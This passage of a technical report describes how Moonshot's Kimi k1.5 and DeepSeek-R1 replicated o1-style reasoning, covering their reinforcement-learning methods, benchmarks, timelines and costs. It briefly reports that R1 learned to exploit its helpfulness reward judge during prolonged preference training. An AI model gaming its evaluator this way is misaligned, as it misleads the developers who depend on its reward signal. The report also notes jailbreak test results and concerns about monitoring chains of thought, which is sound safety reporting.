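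| QwQ-32B-Preview | 27–28 Nov 2024 | 76–77 | 32.5 billion | Weights | 50.0% | 90.6% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | Undisclosed | API preview and paper | 77.5% | 96.2% |

The MATH scores for QwQ and Kimi k1.5 come from a subset of 500 problems. The QwQ scores are the ones DeepSeek and Moonshot both listed in January, while the other models' scores come from the companies that made them. The November models beat o1-preview by at most two or three questions on the 30-question AIME. Test conditions also affected the results, as DeepSeek gave o1-preview a Codeforces rating of 1,428, while OpenAI had reported 1,258. The companies behind the November models also compared them with o1-preview, which was easier to beat than the full o1. OpenAI's September post had already listed 74.4% on AIME for the full o1, and none of the November models came near that.

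Google responded with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model that it opened to developers on 19 December, 98 days after OpenAI's announcement. Like DeepSeek, Google displayed the model's reasoning, but it did not release the weights or the training method.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5

Moonshot released a new reasoning model each month from November to January, according to Longport: k0-math, a model that reasoned about images, and k1.5, which handles both text and images. The blogger morluto says k1.5 and R1 were released on the same day. Moonshot kept k1.5's weights private and offered a preview through its API, as TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* reported. But *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), posted to a preprint server on 22 January, describes the training at length.

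They began with a little supervised fine-tuning on a small set of long, verified solutions that included planning, self-checking and changes of approach. Reinforcement learning followed. In each round the model makes several attempts at a question x. An attempt a contains both the reasoning and the answer, and its reward R(a) is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write π_old for the model at the start of the round and π for the model as training changes it. The aim of the round is to maximise

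E[R(a)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_old),

where E is the average over the model's own attempts, KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and τ sets the cost of moving.

The exact solution to this problem is to multiply the old probability of every attempt by exp(R(a)/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the model gets a question right 25% of the time and τ = 1, the probabilities of right attempts are multiplied by 2.72 and those of wrong ones by 1, so the success rate rises to 0.68/(0.68 + 0.75), or about 48%. With τ = 0.5, it would rise to 71%.

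A language model has far too many possible attempts for anyone to compute this directly. Du and colleagues instead move towards the solution using k sampled attempts per question. They change the model's parameters in the direction

(1/k) Σ [ (R(a) − R̄) · ∇ log π(a|x) − (τ/2) · ∇ ( log [π(a|x)/π_old(a|x)] )² ],

where the sum runs over the k attempts and R̄ is their average reward. If two attempts out of eight are right, R̄ is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The squared term keeps the model from drifting too far in a single round. Wrong attempts push the model away from what it did, whereas STaR simply threw them out. Du and colleagues compared their update with a method that, like STaR, trains only on good attempts, and found that theirs needed fewer samples to reach the same accuracy.

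Kimi k1.5's context during this training ran to 128,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeekMath had limited solutions to 1,024 tokens. Du and colleagues saw accuracy keep improving as they extended the context and the responses grew longer. Very long attempts are awkward to train on because a single one can delay the rest of its batch. Moonshot's system therefore limits how much text it generates per round, saves the unfinished attempts and continues them in the next round.

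Moonshot also used long contexts in place of tree search. Du and colleagues pointed out that one long text can hold everything a search program keeps track of, as a sequence of ideas, verdicts on them and returns to earlier points. A model that learns to write such a text does the searching itself, and the number of tokens it writes corresponds to the search budget. Qin and colleagues had tried to produce texts like this in October by stitching together branches of a search tree. Moonshot's model first saw examples of them during fine-tuning, then learned from the reward which habits led to right answers.

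Du and colleagues left out the value model, which they call a value function, for a related reason. Even a perfect one would penalise a faulty step, although a model that notices the error and recovers has practised a skill it will need on harder problems. They offered this as a hypothesis, and it isn't conclusive, because a good value function would also give the recovery a large credit, since the chance of success jumps at that point.

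Rewarding only the final answer has a drawback, which is that the model has no reason to be brief. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, had already run into this with k0-math. In KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, Yang said the company did not want the model to ponder simple equations for too long. For k1.5, Du and colleagues added a length reward. Among the attempts at one question, they computed

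λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest).

Correct attempts receive λ, and wrong ones receive λ only if it is negative. For attempts of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. A correct 2,000-token attempt therefore gains half a point, a wrong one of the same length gains nothing, and a 10,000-token attempt loses half a point whether it is right or wrong. Du and colleagues then multiplied these values by a weight. They introduced the penalty only after an initial phase of training, because it slowed early learning.

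Moonshot's researchers put much of their effort into choosing training problems for Kimi k1.5. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often an earlier version of the model solved it in ten attempts. They excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which a model can get right by luck, and proofs, which are hard to check automatically. They also asked a model to guess each answer without any reasoning, and dropped the question if any of eight guesses was right. Training moved from easier problems to harder ones and sampled each problem in proportion to the model's failure rate on it, so a problem with a 20% success rate came up eight times as often as one with 90%.

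Checking a final answer takes more than comparing text, which would mark a² − 4 wrong if the reference answer were (a + 2)(a − 2), even though the two are equal. Moonshot trained a model to reason about whether an answer matched the reference before grading it. In manual spot checks, this grader was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for a conventional reward model. So k1.5 did learn from a trained grader, but the grader's task was much easier than a process reward model's, because it was given the correct answer and did not judge the steps.

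Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, about one question more than o1's 74.4%, and 96.2% on the 500 MATH problems, where o1 scored 94.8%. Moonshot also used the long-reasoning model to improve a model that gives short answers. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* reported that an extra round of reinforcement learning for shorter responses cut their average length by around 20% on AIME and 10% on MATH. The short-answer version still scored 60.8% on AIME, well above o1-preview.

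### Two versions of the same simple method

DeepSeek published a similar method in the same week as Moonshot. Both companies sampled several attempts per question, checked the final answers, and compared each attempt's score with the group's average. Neither used tree search, process reward models or value functions.

The two methods weight attempts slightly differently. Du and colleagues at Moonshot subtract the group's average reward, while DeepSeek's GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary. For two right attempts out of eight, the division changes Moonshot's weights of +0.75 and −0.25 to about +1.73 and −0.58. It gives relatively more influence to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. DeepSeek checked mathematical answers with fixed rules, while Moonshot used its trained grader.

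Their reasons for dropping the value function differ as well. Moonshot argued that even an accurate one would train the model toward the wrong behavior, while DeepSeek objected that an accurate one is hard to get and takes a lot of computing resources to run. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares GRPO with PPO, which has a value function, on a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse on MATH with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. In the tuned setting, credit comes from the final reward and the value function supplies only a baseline. Training could therefore work with a value function as long as it did not rely on it heavily, and leaving it out mainly saved memory and tuning.

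### Why so many arrived at once

When people independently discover the same thing at about the same time, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection, the usual explanation is that earlier work had put the discovery within reach. That could also explain why the laboratories of late 2024 produced similar results so close together, but they were not fully independent, because they could all read OpenAI's announcement. The timing could also mean that o1 proved the goal reachable, or that information had leaked out of OpenAI.

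Release dates are also only a rough guide to when labs made their discoveries, because companies choose when to publish and a rival's launch gives them a reason to hurry. DeepSeek released a preview without a model card four days after k0-math. The underlying work may have been spread over many more months than the launches.

There are signs that some of this work started before September 2024, as we would expect if the idea was ripe. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February. Yang told KrASIA in November that Moonshot had been working on reinforcement learning "from early on". That is weaker evidence, since Yang gave no date, did not say whether the work involved long chains of thought, and was promoting a rival to o1 at the time. k0-math came 65 days after o1-preview, which also suggests an earlier start, because that is very little time to collect problems, write the training software and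 train a model without earlier work. DeepSeek later succeeded with plain reinforcement learning on a Qwen model older than o1, which suggests that the ingredients were already available, though not that anyone would have combined them without seeing o1.

But the availability of the ideas does not by itself explain the order of events. STaR was published in 2022, yet no company released a model that reasoned at o1's length until OpenAI did. Four others then did so within 100 days. Google is the clearest example. Its researchers had helped write both STaR and the summer 2024 study of test-time compute by Snell and colleagues, and it had far more compute than Moonshot or DeepSeek, yet it released its first such model more than three months after OpenAI. If the published ideas had been enough for a company to commit to building such a model, Google was better placed than any other to go first.

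Better base models could also explain why the releases came so close together. Alibaba built QwQ on Qwen2.5, which it released a week after OpenAI announced o1, so QwQ could hardly have appeared much sooner in the same form. Applying one simple training recipe to a series of older base models would test this explanation. If the recipe failed on models from 2023 but worked on those from mid-2024, much of the timing could be explained without o1.

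The influence of o1 is easy to document. Du and colleagues cite OpenAI's post for the core idea, Willison called QwQ "clearly inspired" by o1, and Moonshot and DeepSeek both measured their models against o1-preview. It is harder to tell whether the announcement started these projects or sped up existing ones. Dated experiment logs and compute budgets would show whether a company was already training on long chains of thought in August 2024 or shifted to it suddenly after 12 September. Most likely, on the available evidence, the components already existed and OpenAI's announcement persuaded several companies to put serious resources into combining them.

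A leak could have come from an OpenAI employee describing the method, customers extracting reasoning through the API, or OpenAI's text ending up in someone's training data. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some web pages used to pretrain R1's base model contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", but said it had not deliberately added such material in the final phase of pretraining. Those answers may have helped the base model solve problems. They are unlikely to have included much of o1's hidden reasoning, and DeepSeek could not have learned from them what to reward.

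DeepSeek also tried process reward models and tree search, which a company with a leaked recipe should have skipped. Moonshot and DeepSeek differed in their update rules, answer checking and handling of length, though two companies with the same leak should have ended up with similar details. It is therefore unlikely that either had a detailed leak. A hint as short as "no tree search" would also have been valuable, but it would have left no trace in either paper. QwQ is harder to judge. The Shanghai team's model showed that distillation from o1-mini could produce scores like QwQ's, and Alibaba published nothing that would show whether QwQ was trained that way or by reinforcement learning.

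## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained and how close it came to o1

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1 went through four stages of training, which made its reasoning easier to read and its answers more useful outside mathematics and programming. R1 is the model that DeepSeek compared with the full o1.

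DeepSeek described both models in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025. Interconnects called R1 a true replication of o1 but complained that DeepSeek had left out the training problems, the exact scale of the rewards and the training software. DeepSeek supplied much of this information in a longer version, which *Nature* published in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

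### R1-Zero: rewards for results only

R1-Zero's training prompt told the model to reason between one pair of tags and then answer between another. DeepSeek deliberately left out advice on how to reason, such as "check your work", because it wanted to see what the model would do without it. As Interconnects pointed out, most base models ramble and never stop, so the tags also helped by marking a final answer that a program could check.

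The reward for each attempt gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward was verifiable, based on the known answer in mathematics and on test cases in programming. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the right tags.

Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover. When people write out a solution, they tend to leave out the steps where they checked and reconsidered their work.

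The run lasted 10,400 updates. Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 after update 8,200. This was a lot of reinforcement learning for the time. The team behind Interconnects normally trained its models for hundreds of updates, and its largest for only about 50.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

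GRPO judges each attempt against other attempts at the same question. Write x for the question, a₁ to a_G for a group of G attempts and r₁ to r_G for their rewards. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

which is the distance of its reward from the group's average, counted in standard deviations.

With two correct attempts out of eight again, the mean reward is 0.25, and the average squared distance from it is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

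If only one of eight attempts were correct, its advantage would be +2.65 and that of each wrong attempt −0.38, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all. Once every attempt uses the tags, the format reward also stops having an effect, because adding the same bonus to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

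GRPO then adjusts the model to increase

J = E[ (1/G) Σ ( min( ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · D_i ) ],

where E is the average over questions and groups of attempts, and the sum runs over the attempts in a group. The ratio ρ_i = π(a_i|x)/π_old(a_i|x) compares the probability of an attempt under the current model, π, with its probability under the version that wrote it, π_old. The two differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, split them into 16 batches, and updated the model after each batch. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as the batches go by. In the example, raising ρ from 1 to 1.1 for a correct attempt adds 0.173 to that attempt's term, and lowering it to 0.9 for a wrong attempt adds 0.058.

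The clip function limits how much one attempt can increase J. Once a correct attempt's ratio passes 1 + ε, raising it further has no effect. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, so the limit applied only when a correct attempt had become more than eleven times as likely. DeepSeek found that a lower ε could cut off the learning signal from many tokens and make the model worse, while a higher one could make training unstable.

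The last term penalises the model for moving away from π_ref, an earlier copy of itself. For each attempt,

D_i = π_ref(a_i|x)/π(a_i|x) − log[π_ref(a_i|x)/π(a_i|x)] − 1,

which is zero when the two models agree. If training has doubled an attempt's probability, D_i is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. DeepSeek multiplied this by β = 0.001 and replaced the earlier copy with the current model every 400 updates, so the penalty was a light one.

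GRPO gives every token of a correct attempt the same advantage, even the tokens of a mistake that the model later fixed. But over millions of attempts, unfixed mistakes appear mostly in wrong attempts and successful corrections mostly in correct ones, so training still favours correcting mistakes.

### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME 2024. Its final pass@1 was 71.0% in the January preprint but 77.9% in the *Nature* version, a difference of about two of the 30 questions. The January figure may come from before update 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the length limit, which it says caused a jump in both accuracy and response length. The score on GPQA Diamond also rose between the two versions, from 73.3% to 75.8%, but the scores on MATH, Codeforces and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, are identical. A later version of the model would probably have changed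 those scores too, so DeepSeek may have rerun only some of the tests.

Either figure puts R1-Zero near the 74.4% OpenAI reported for o1 in September. R1-Zero was well behind in programming, where the preprint lists 50.0% on LiveCodeBench for R1-Zero and 63.4% for o1.

The improvement came mostly on hard problems. DeepSeek split the MATH test by difficulty and found that accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. Accuracy rose over the whole run from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5, the hardest.

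R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though no reward depended on length. DeepSeek asked three people to choose words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and counted them in the model's output. The count rose five- to sevenfold. Longer answers may account for a good part of that increase, and the raw count does not show whether reflection took up a larger share of the text.

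R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" increased less gradually. The model hardly used it early on, used it occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after update 8,000. DeepSeek took this to mean that the model learned different kinds of reflection at different stages. The sharp increase also came close to the point where DeepSeek doubled the length limit, which gave the model more room to reconsider its answers.

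In DeepSeek's best-known example, from partway through the run, the model was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice and reached an awkward fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. This shows that the model could abandon an approach and start again, as o1 did in OpenAI's published samples. However, a single chosen example is weak evidence of how often starting again led to a correct answer.

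R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, probably because most of V3-Base's training text is in those two languages. It scored only 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows formatting instructions, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 86.1%. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only problems with checkable answers, so it was never rewarded for being readable or writing well.

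### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base instead of continuing from R1-Zero's parameters, but its training data included examples that R1-Zero wrote. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek listed the following problems used in R1's reinforcement learning.

| Kind of problem | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with the known answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | Test cases |
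| Science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Match with the correct option or number |
| General requests | 66,000 | Learned reward models |

The description accompanying the list also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub and 12,000 questions that test for harmful answers. DeepSeek and Moonshot both excluded mathematical proofs. Moonshot also excluded multiple-choice questions, but DeepSeek kept them, and they make up its whole science set.

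The first four rows add up to 80,000 problems, but R1-Zero appears to have used more. DeepSeek says the model's 10,400 updates of 32 problems each amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 problems. DeepSeek's account of the data is therefore still incomplete, even after the additions in *Nature*.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to a reference model's on everyday requests.

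| Model | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 50.0% | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after cold-start examples | 57.5% | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| R1 after reasoning RL | 63.5% | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| R1 after fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 64.6% | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1 after the final RL | 65.9% | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

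DeepSeek began by fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand cold-start examples, each a long chain of thought. It had R1-Zero attempt each question several times and kept the attempts that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The rewriting also led R1 to say "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns.

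DeepSeek said it added this stage mainly to improve the user's experience, and warned that the first-person style might lead people to trust the model too much. It wrote that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's first-person style is therefore partly a design choice, and R1-Zero is better evidence of what reinforcement learning produces without such guidance.

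After this stage the model scored 7.5 points higher than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench but 19 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek blamed the lower AIME score on the small number of examples.

DeepSeek then trained the model's reasoning with the same kind of reinforcement learning it had used for R1-Zero, adding a reward for keeping to a single language. This reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so on an English question, a chain with 90 English words out of 100 earns 0.9. In a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent but lowered programming scores slightly and mathematics scores hardly at all. This whole training stage added 6 points on LiveCodeBench and 15 on AIME.

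**Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples.** DeepSeek then used the improved model to generate a much larger set of examples. It sampled several answers to each question, kept only the correct ones, and removed reasoning chains that mixed languages or were hard to read. When a fixed rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the known correct answer. The final set had 804,745 samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in programming, about 20,500 in science and logic, and 177,812 on general subjects such as writing and translation. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set instead of continuing to train the model that had generated the reasoning samples.

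This stage is close to one round of STaR, but STaR started from what its small model could already do, while DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to produce a model that reasoned well. The stage added only 1.1 points on LiveCodeBench. It helped practical programming much more, raising the score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, from 25.6% to 44.8%.

The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 updates and mixed problems that had checkable answers with general requests. DeepSeek trained two reward models for the general requests, one to judge helpfulness and the other safety. The safety model read the chain of thought as well as the answer. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chain of thought, so it had argued against training it this way.

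DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 updates. When it used them for longer, the model learned to exploit the helpfulness judge. In one experiment, the model's reward kept rising while its Codeforces results fell.

The final stage added 1.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 25.5 on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek described the gains in mathematics and code as marginal. This is true of most tests in those areas, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than at any earlier stage.

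The final R1 scored 15.9 points higher than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench, and 13.5 of those points had been gained by the end of the reasoning RL stage. R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy problems, which left little room for improvement on them. Accuracy rose from 59% to 83% on medium problems and doubled from 17% to 34% on hard ones.

The extra training stages also lowered scores on some benchmarks. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, while R1 scored 71.5%. On the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 scored 78.8%. A laboratory interested only in difficult science and mathematics might have done better to keep R1-Zero, even though it mixed languages.

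### R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with o1-1217, the version of the full o1 that OpenAI opened to developers on 17 December 2024.

| Test | R1 | o1-1217 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH (500 problems), pass@1 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces, rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
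| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| AIME 2025, problems solved out of 15 | 11.3 | 12.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o1 were level in competition mathematics and competitive programming. Their AIME 2024 scores differed by a fifth of one question. o1 was ahead in science, code editing and especially factual recall.

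DeepSeek took o1's scores on the main benchmarks from OpenAI's reports because OpenAI's API is hard to reach from mainland China. VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens its most powerful model o1 up to third party developers* gives the same 79.2% on AIME and 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* puts the December model at 42.6% on SimpleQA, which would cut R1's deficit from 16.9 points to 12.5. The preprint lists 63.4% on LiveCodeBench for both the September and the December versions of o1, so DeepSeek may have used one version's score for both, and R1's small lead there means little. Test conditions again affect the Codeforces ratings. The preprint gives the September o1 a rating of 1,843, while OpenAI had reported 1,673, and that 170-point difference is much larger than the 32-point gap between R1 and o1, so the gap means little.

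R1's weaknesses have different likely causes. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model cannot work out by reasoning if it never learned them. V3-Base scored 20.1% on it before further training, so R1's 30.1% probably reflects the limits of the base model. DeepSeek attributed R1's weakness in code editing to having done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, which it had limited because each check took so long. In science, R1-Zero had matched o1, scoring 75.8% to o1's 75.7%, so R1 seems to have fallen behind o1 during the training stages that made it pleasant to use.

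R1 may also have seen some of the test questions. AIME 2024 took place before V3-Base's knowledge cutoff of July 2024, and its problems were discussed online. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with test questions, and took the math problems for later training from competitions held before 2023. It acknowledged that filtering by matching sequences misses paraphrases.

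AIME 2025 is the better test because nobody had written about its problems when DeepSeek trained R1. R1 solved 75% of them, compared with 79.8% on AIME 2024. The drop is less than one question, so if R1 had memorised any of the 2024 problems, this added little to its score. o1 solved 80% of the 2025 problems. DeepSeek combined the 2025 results with scores on AMC 12, an easier contest from late 2024, to see whether each model would have qualified for the US national olympiad. R1 scored 256.7 points and o1 261.0, both above the threshold of 251.5, while the average human participant scored 123.7. The source of o1's AIME 2025 score is unclear. The exam was held after OpenAI's December reports, so DeepSeek must have got the score elsewhere.

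Like o1, R1 also used more reasoning tokens on harder problems. It solved 61.8% of 366 problems from competitions held in 2024, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking the majority vote of 64 attempts raised R1's AIME 2024 score to 86.7%, so a single attempt still missed some answers that the model could find.

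R1 matched only the standard version of o1, the one in the table. Alongside it, OpenAI had launched o1 pro mode, a stronger and more expensive setting that uses more computing for each question. According to TechTarget, pro mode scored 86% on AIME, compared with 78% for standard o1.

Nearly all of these figures come from the two companies. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, is more independent. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model in its ranking that corrects for style. Interconnects judged R1 to be "in the ballpark" of o1 but would still have picked OpenAI's model if forced to choose, because it thought OpenAI had less incentive to chase test scores. It also noted that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. Eight months later, one of the outside researchers interviewed for *Secrets of DeepSeek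 AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) still ranked R1 among the best models for balancing ability and cost in scientific data analysis.

The models were much further apart in safety. DeepSeek tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Jailbreaks raised R1's share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9%, and o1's only from 9.0% to 12.1%. The comparison is not quite even, because the o1 figures include whatever filters OpenAI runs around its model. With DeepSeek's filter on, R1's share under jailbreaks fell to 4.3%, but that filter runs on DeepSeek's servers, and anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without it.

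### How long the replication took

The length of the delay depends on where the count starts.

| Starting point | Date | Time until R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports of OpenAI's Q* project | November 2023 | About 14 months |
| o1 announced, o1-preview released | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Full o1 released in ChatGPT | 5 December 2024 | 46 days |
| o1-1217 opened to developers | 17 December 2024 | 34 days |
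| o3 announced | 20 December 2024 | 31 days |

The 46-day figure fits the usual definition of lag, the time from a model's public release to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. But it overstates how fast DeepSeek worked, because OpenAI had already published scores for the full o1 on 12 September. The 34-day figure, which counts from the release of the exact version in DeepSeek's table, overstates it for the same reason. *Higher Reasoning* noted that customers could not use that version through the API when the full o1 first launched.

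Counting from Q* gives a better idea of OpenAI's internal lead. In November 2023, journalists reported that OpenAI had a project of that name that showed promise in mathematics. If Q* was an early form of o1, OpenAI had a working idea at least 14 months before R1, though early results are a long way from a finished model. The 14 months measure OpenAI's head start. For the first ten, rivals knew little more than the project's name and had no published result to aim at.

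The 130-day count is still the most useful one for a secret method, but it overstates DeepSeek's speed if DeepSeek started before o1's launch. The *Nature* supplement is ambiguous about this. It describes reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B "prior to the launch" of o1, which could mean that DeepSeek was already training a reasoning model before 12 September, or only that the Qwen model was older than o1. DeepSeek said it wanted a base model that had not been exposed to o1-style reasoning, and for that only the model's age matters.

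The final training runs took less than twelve of the 130 days, with about 198 hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and about 80 hours of training for R1. Most of the time must have gone into earlier experiments, data, software and V3-Base, which DeepSeek released only in December.

By January 2025, DeepSeek had caught up with the standard o1 that OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had already shown a better model. On 20 December 2024 it presented o3, which scored 96.7% on AIME 2024, 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and 2,727 on Codeforces, according to *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024). R1 was 17 points behind on AIME, 16 behind on GPQA and almost 700 behind on Codeforces. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported that OpenAI did not explain how o3 worked or say when customers could use it.

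## What DeepSeek-R1 needed besides a method

A laboratory that knew DeepSeek's training method in September 2024 would still have needed a strong base model, hundreds of data-centre GPUs, software to run reinforcement learning on a very large model, and tens of thousands of problems with checkable answers. In January 2025 OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also relied on outputs from OpenAI's models.

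### The cost of the final runs

DeepSeek left R1's costs out of the January preprint and published them eight months later, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The training ran on 512 H800s, GPUs that Nvidia designed for China after the United States banned exports of the company's more powerful chips there in October 2022. DeepSeek calculated the costs by assuming that each GPU rented for $2 an hour, as it had for the base model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

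| Item | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (198 hours on 512 GPUs) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 (about 80 hours on 512 GPUs) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3's own post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
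| **Total for V3** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |

R1 started from V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training. V3-Base cost about $5.57 million to train, and the reasoning training made up 5% of the combined cost. That total includes R1-Zero's training because R1-Zero generated the first drafts of R1's cold-start examples, although R1 did not start from R1-Zero's parameters.

Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 updates took about 69 seconds and used 512 attempts. The cluster had 512 GPUs, so it averaged one attempt per GPU every 69 seconds, including the time to write and check the attempt and adjust the model.

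A later Chinese model makes the total look plausible. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of MiniMax-M1, a model with 456 billion parameters, also ran on 512 H800s, took three weeks and cost about $530,000.

News stories often compare the $294,000 with much larger American figures. A Reuters report carried by CTV News in September 2025 cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. Altman was talking about building models from scratch, which the $294,000 did not cover. Gibney made a fairer comparison between DeepSeek and its rivals by adding the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. The best comparison would be with the reinforcement learning behind o1, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute that took.

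### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek said in the V3 report that its total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it matters. The R1 costs are also incomplete, since they cover only two final runs and the data for one of them.

The supplement describes several experiments that the cost table doesn't list. DeepSeek prepared for R1 with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 GPUs. It ran reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 updates of 512 attempts each, about as many attempts as R1-Zero made. It also trained Qwen2-Math-7B for roughly 10,000 updates. The table also omits the failed runs on small models, the run on a 230-billion-parameter model, and the abandoned work on process reward models and tree search.

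Exploratory runs like these are a normal part of reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI ran each stage of its model's post-training several times to find good settings, because the theory is less developed than for pretraining. The paper gives elapsed training time because it considers a single dollar figure unrepresentative, citing DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example.

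In 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared how much three AI companies spent on final training runs with their total spending on research compute. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending while preparing to go public. Final runs made up a minority of the spending at all three. Epoch AI also considered whether companies that follow the leaders need fewer experiments because they already know what can work. MiniMax's figures fit this idea but Z.ai's did not, and three companies were too few to settle the question.

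Both of DeepSeek's totals also leave out salaries and hardware purchases. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees and access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared the GPUs with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had founded and financed it, and the two used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research. The report estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

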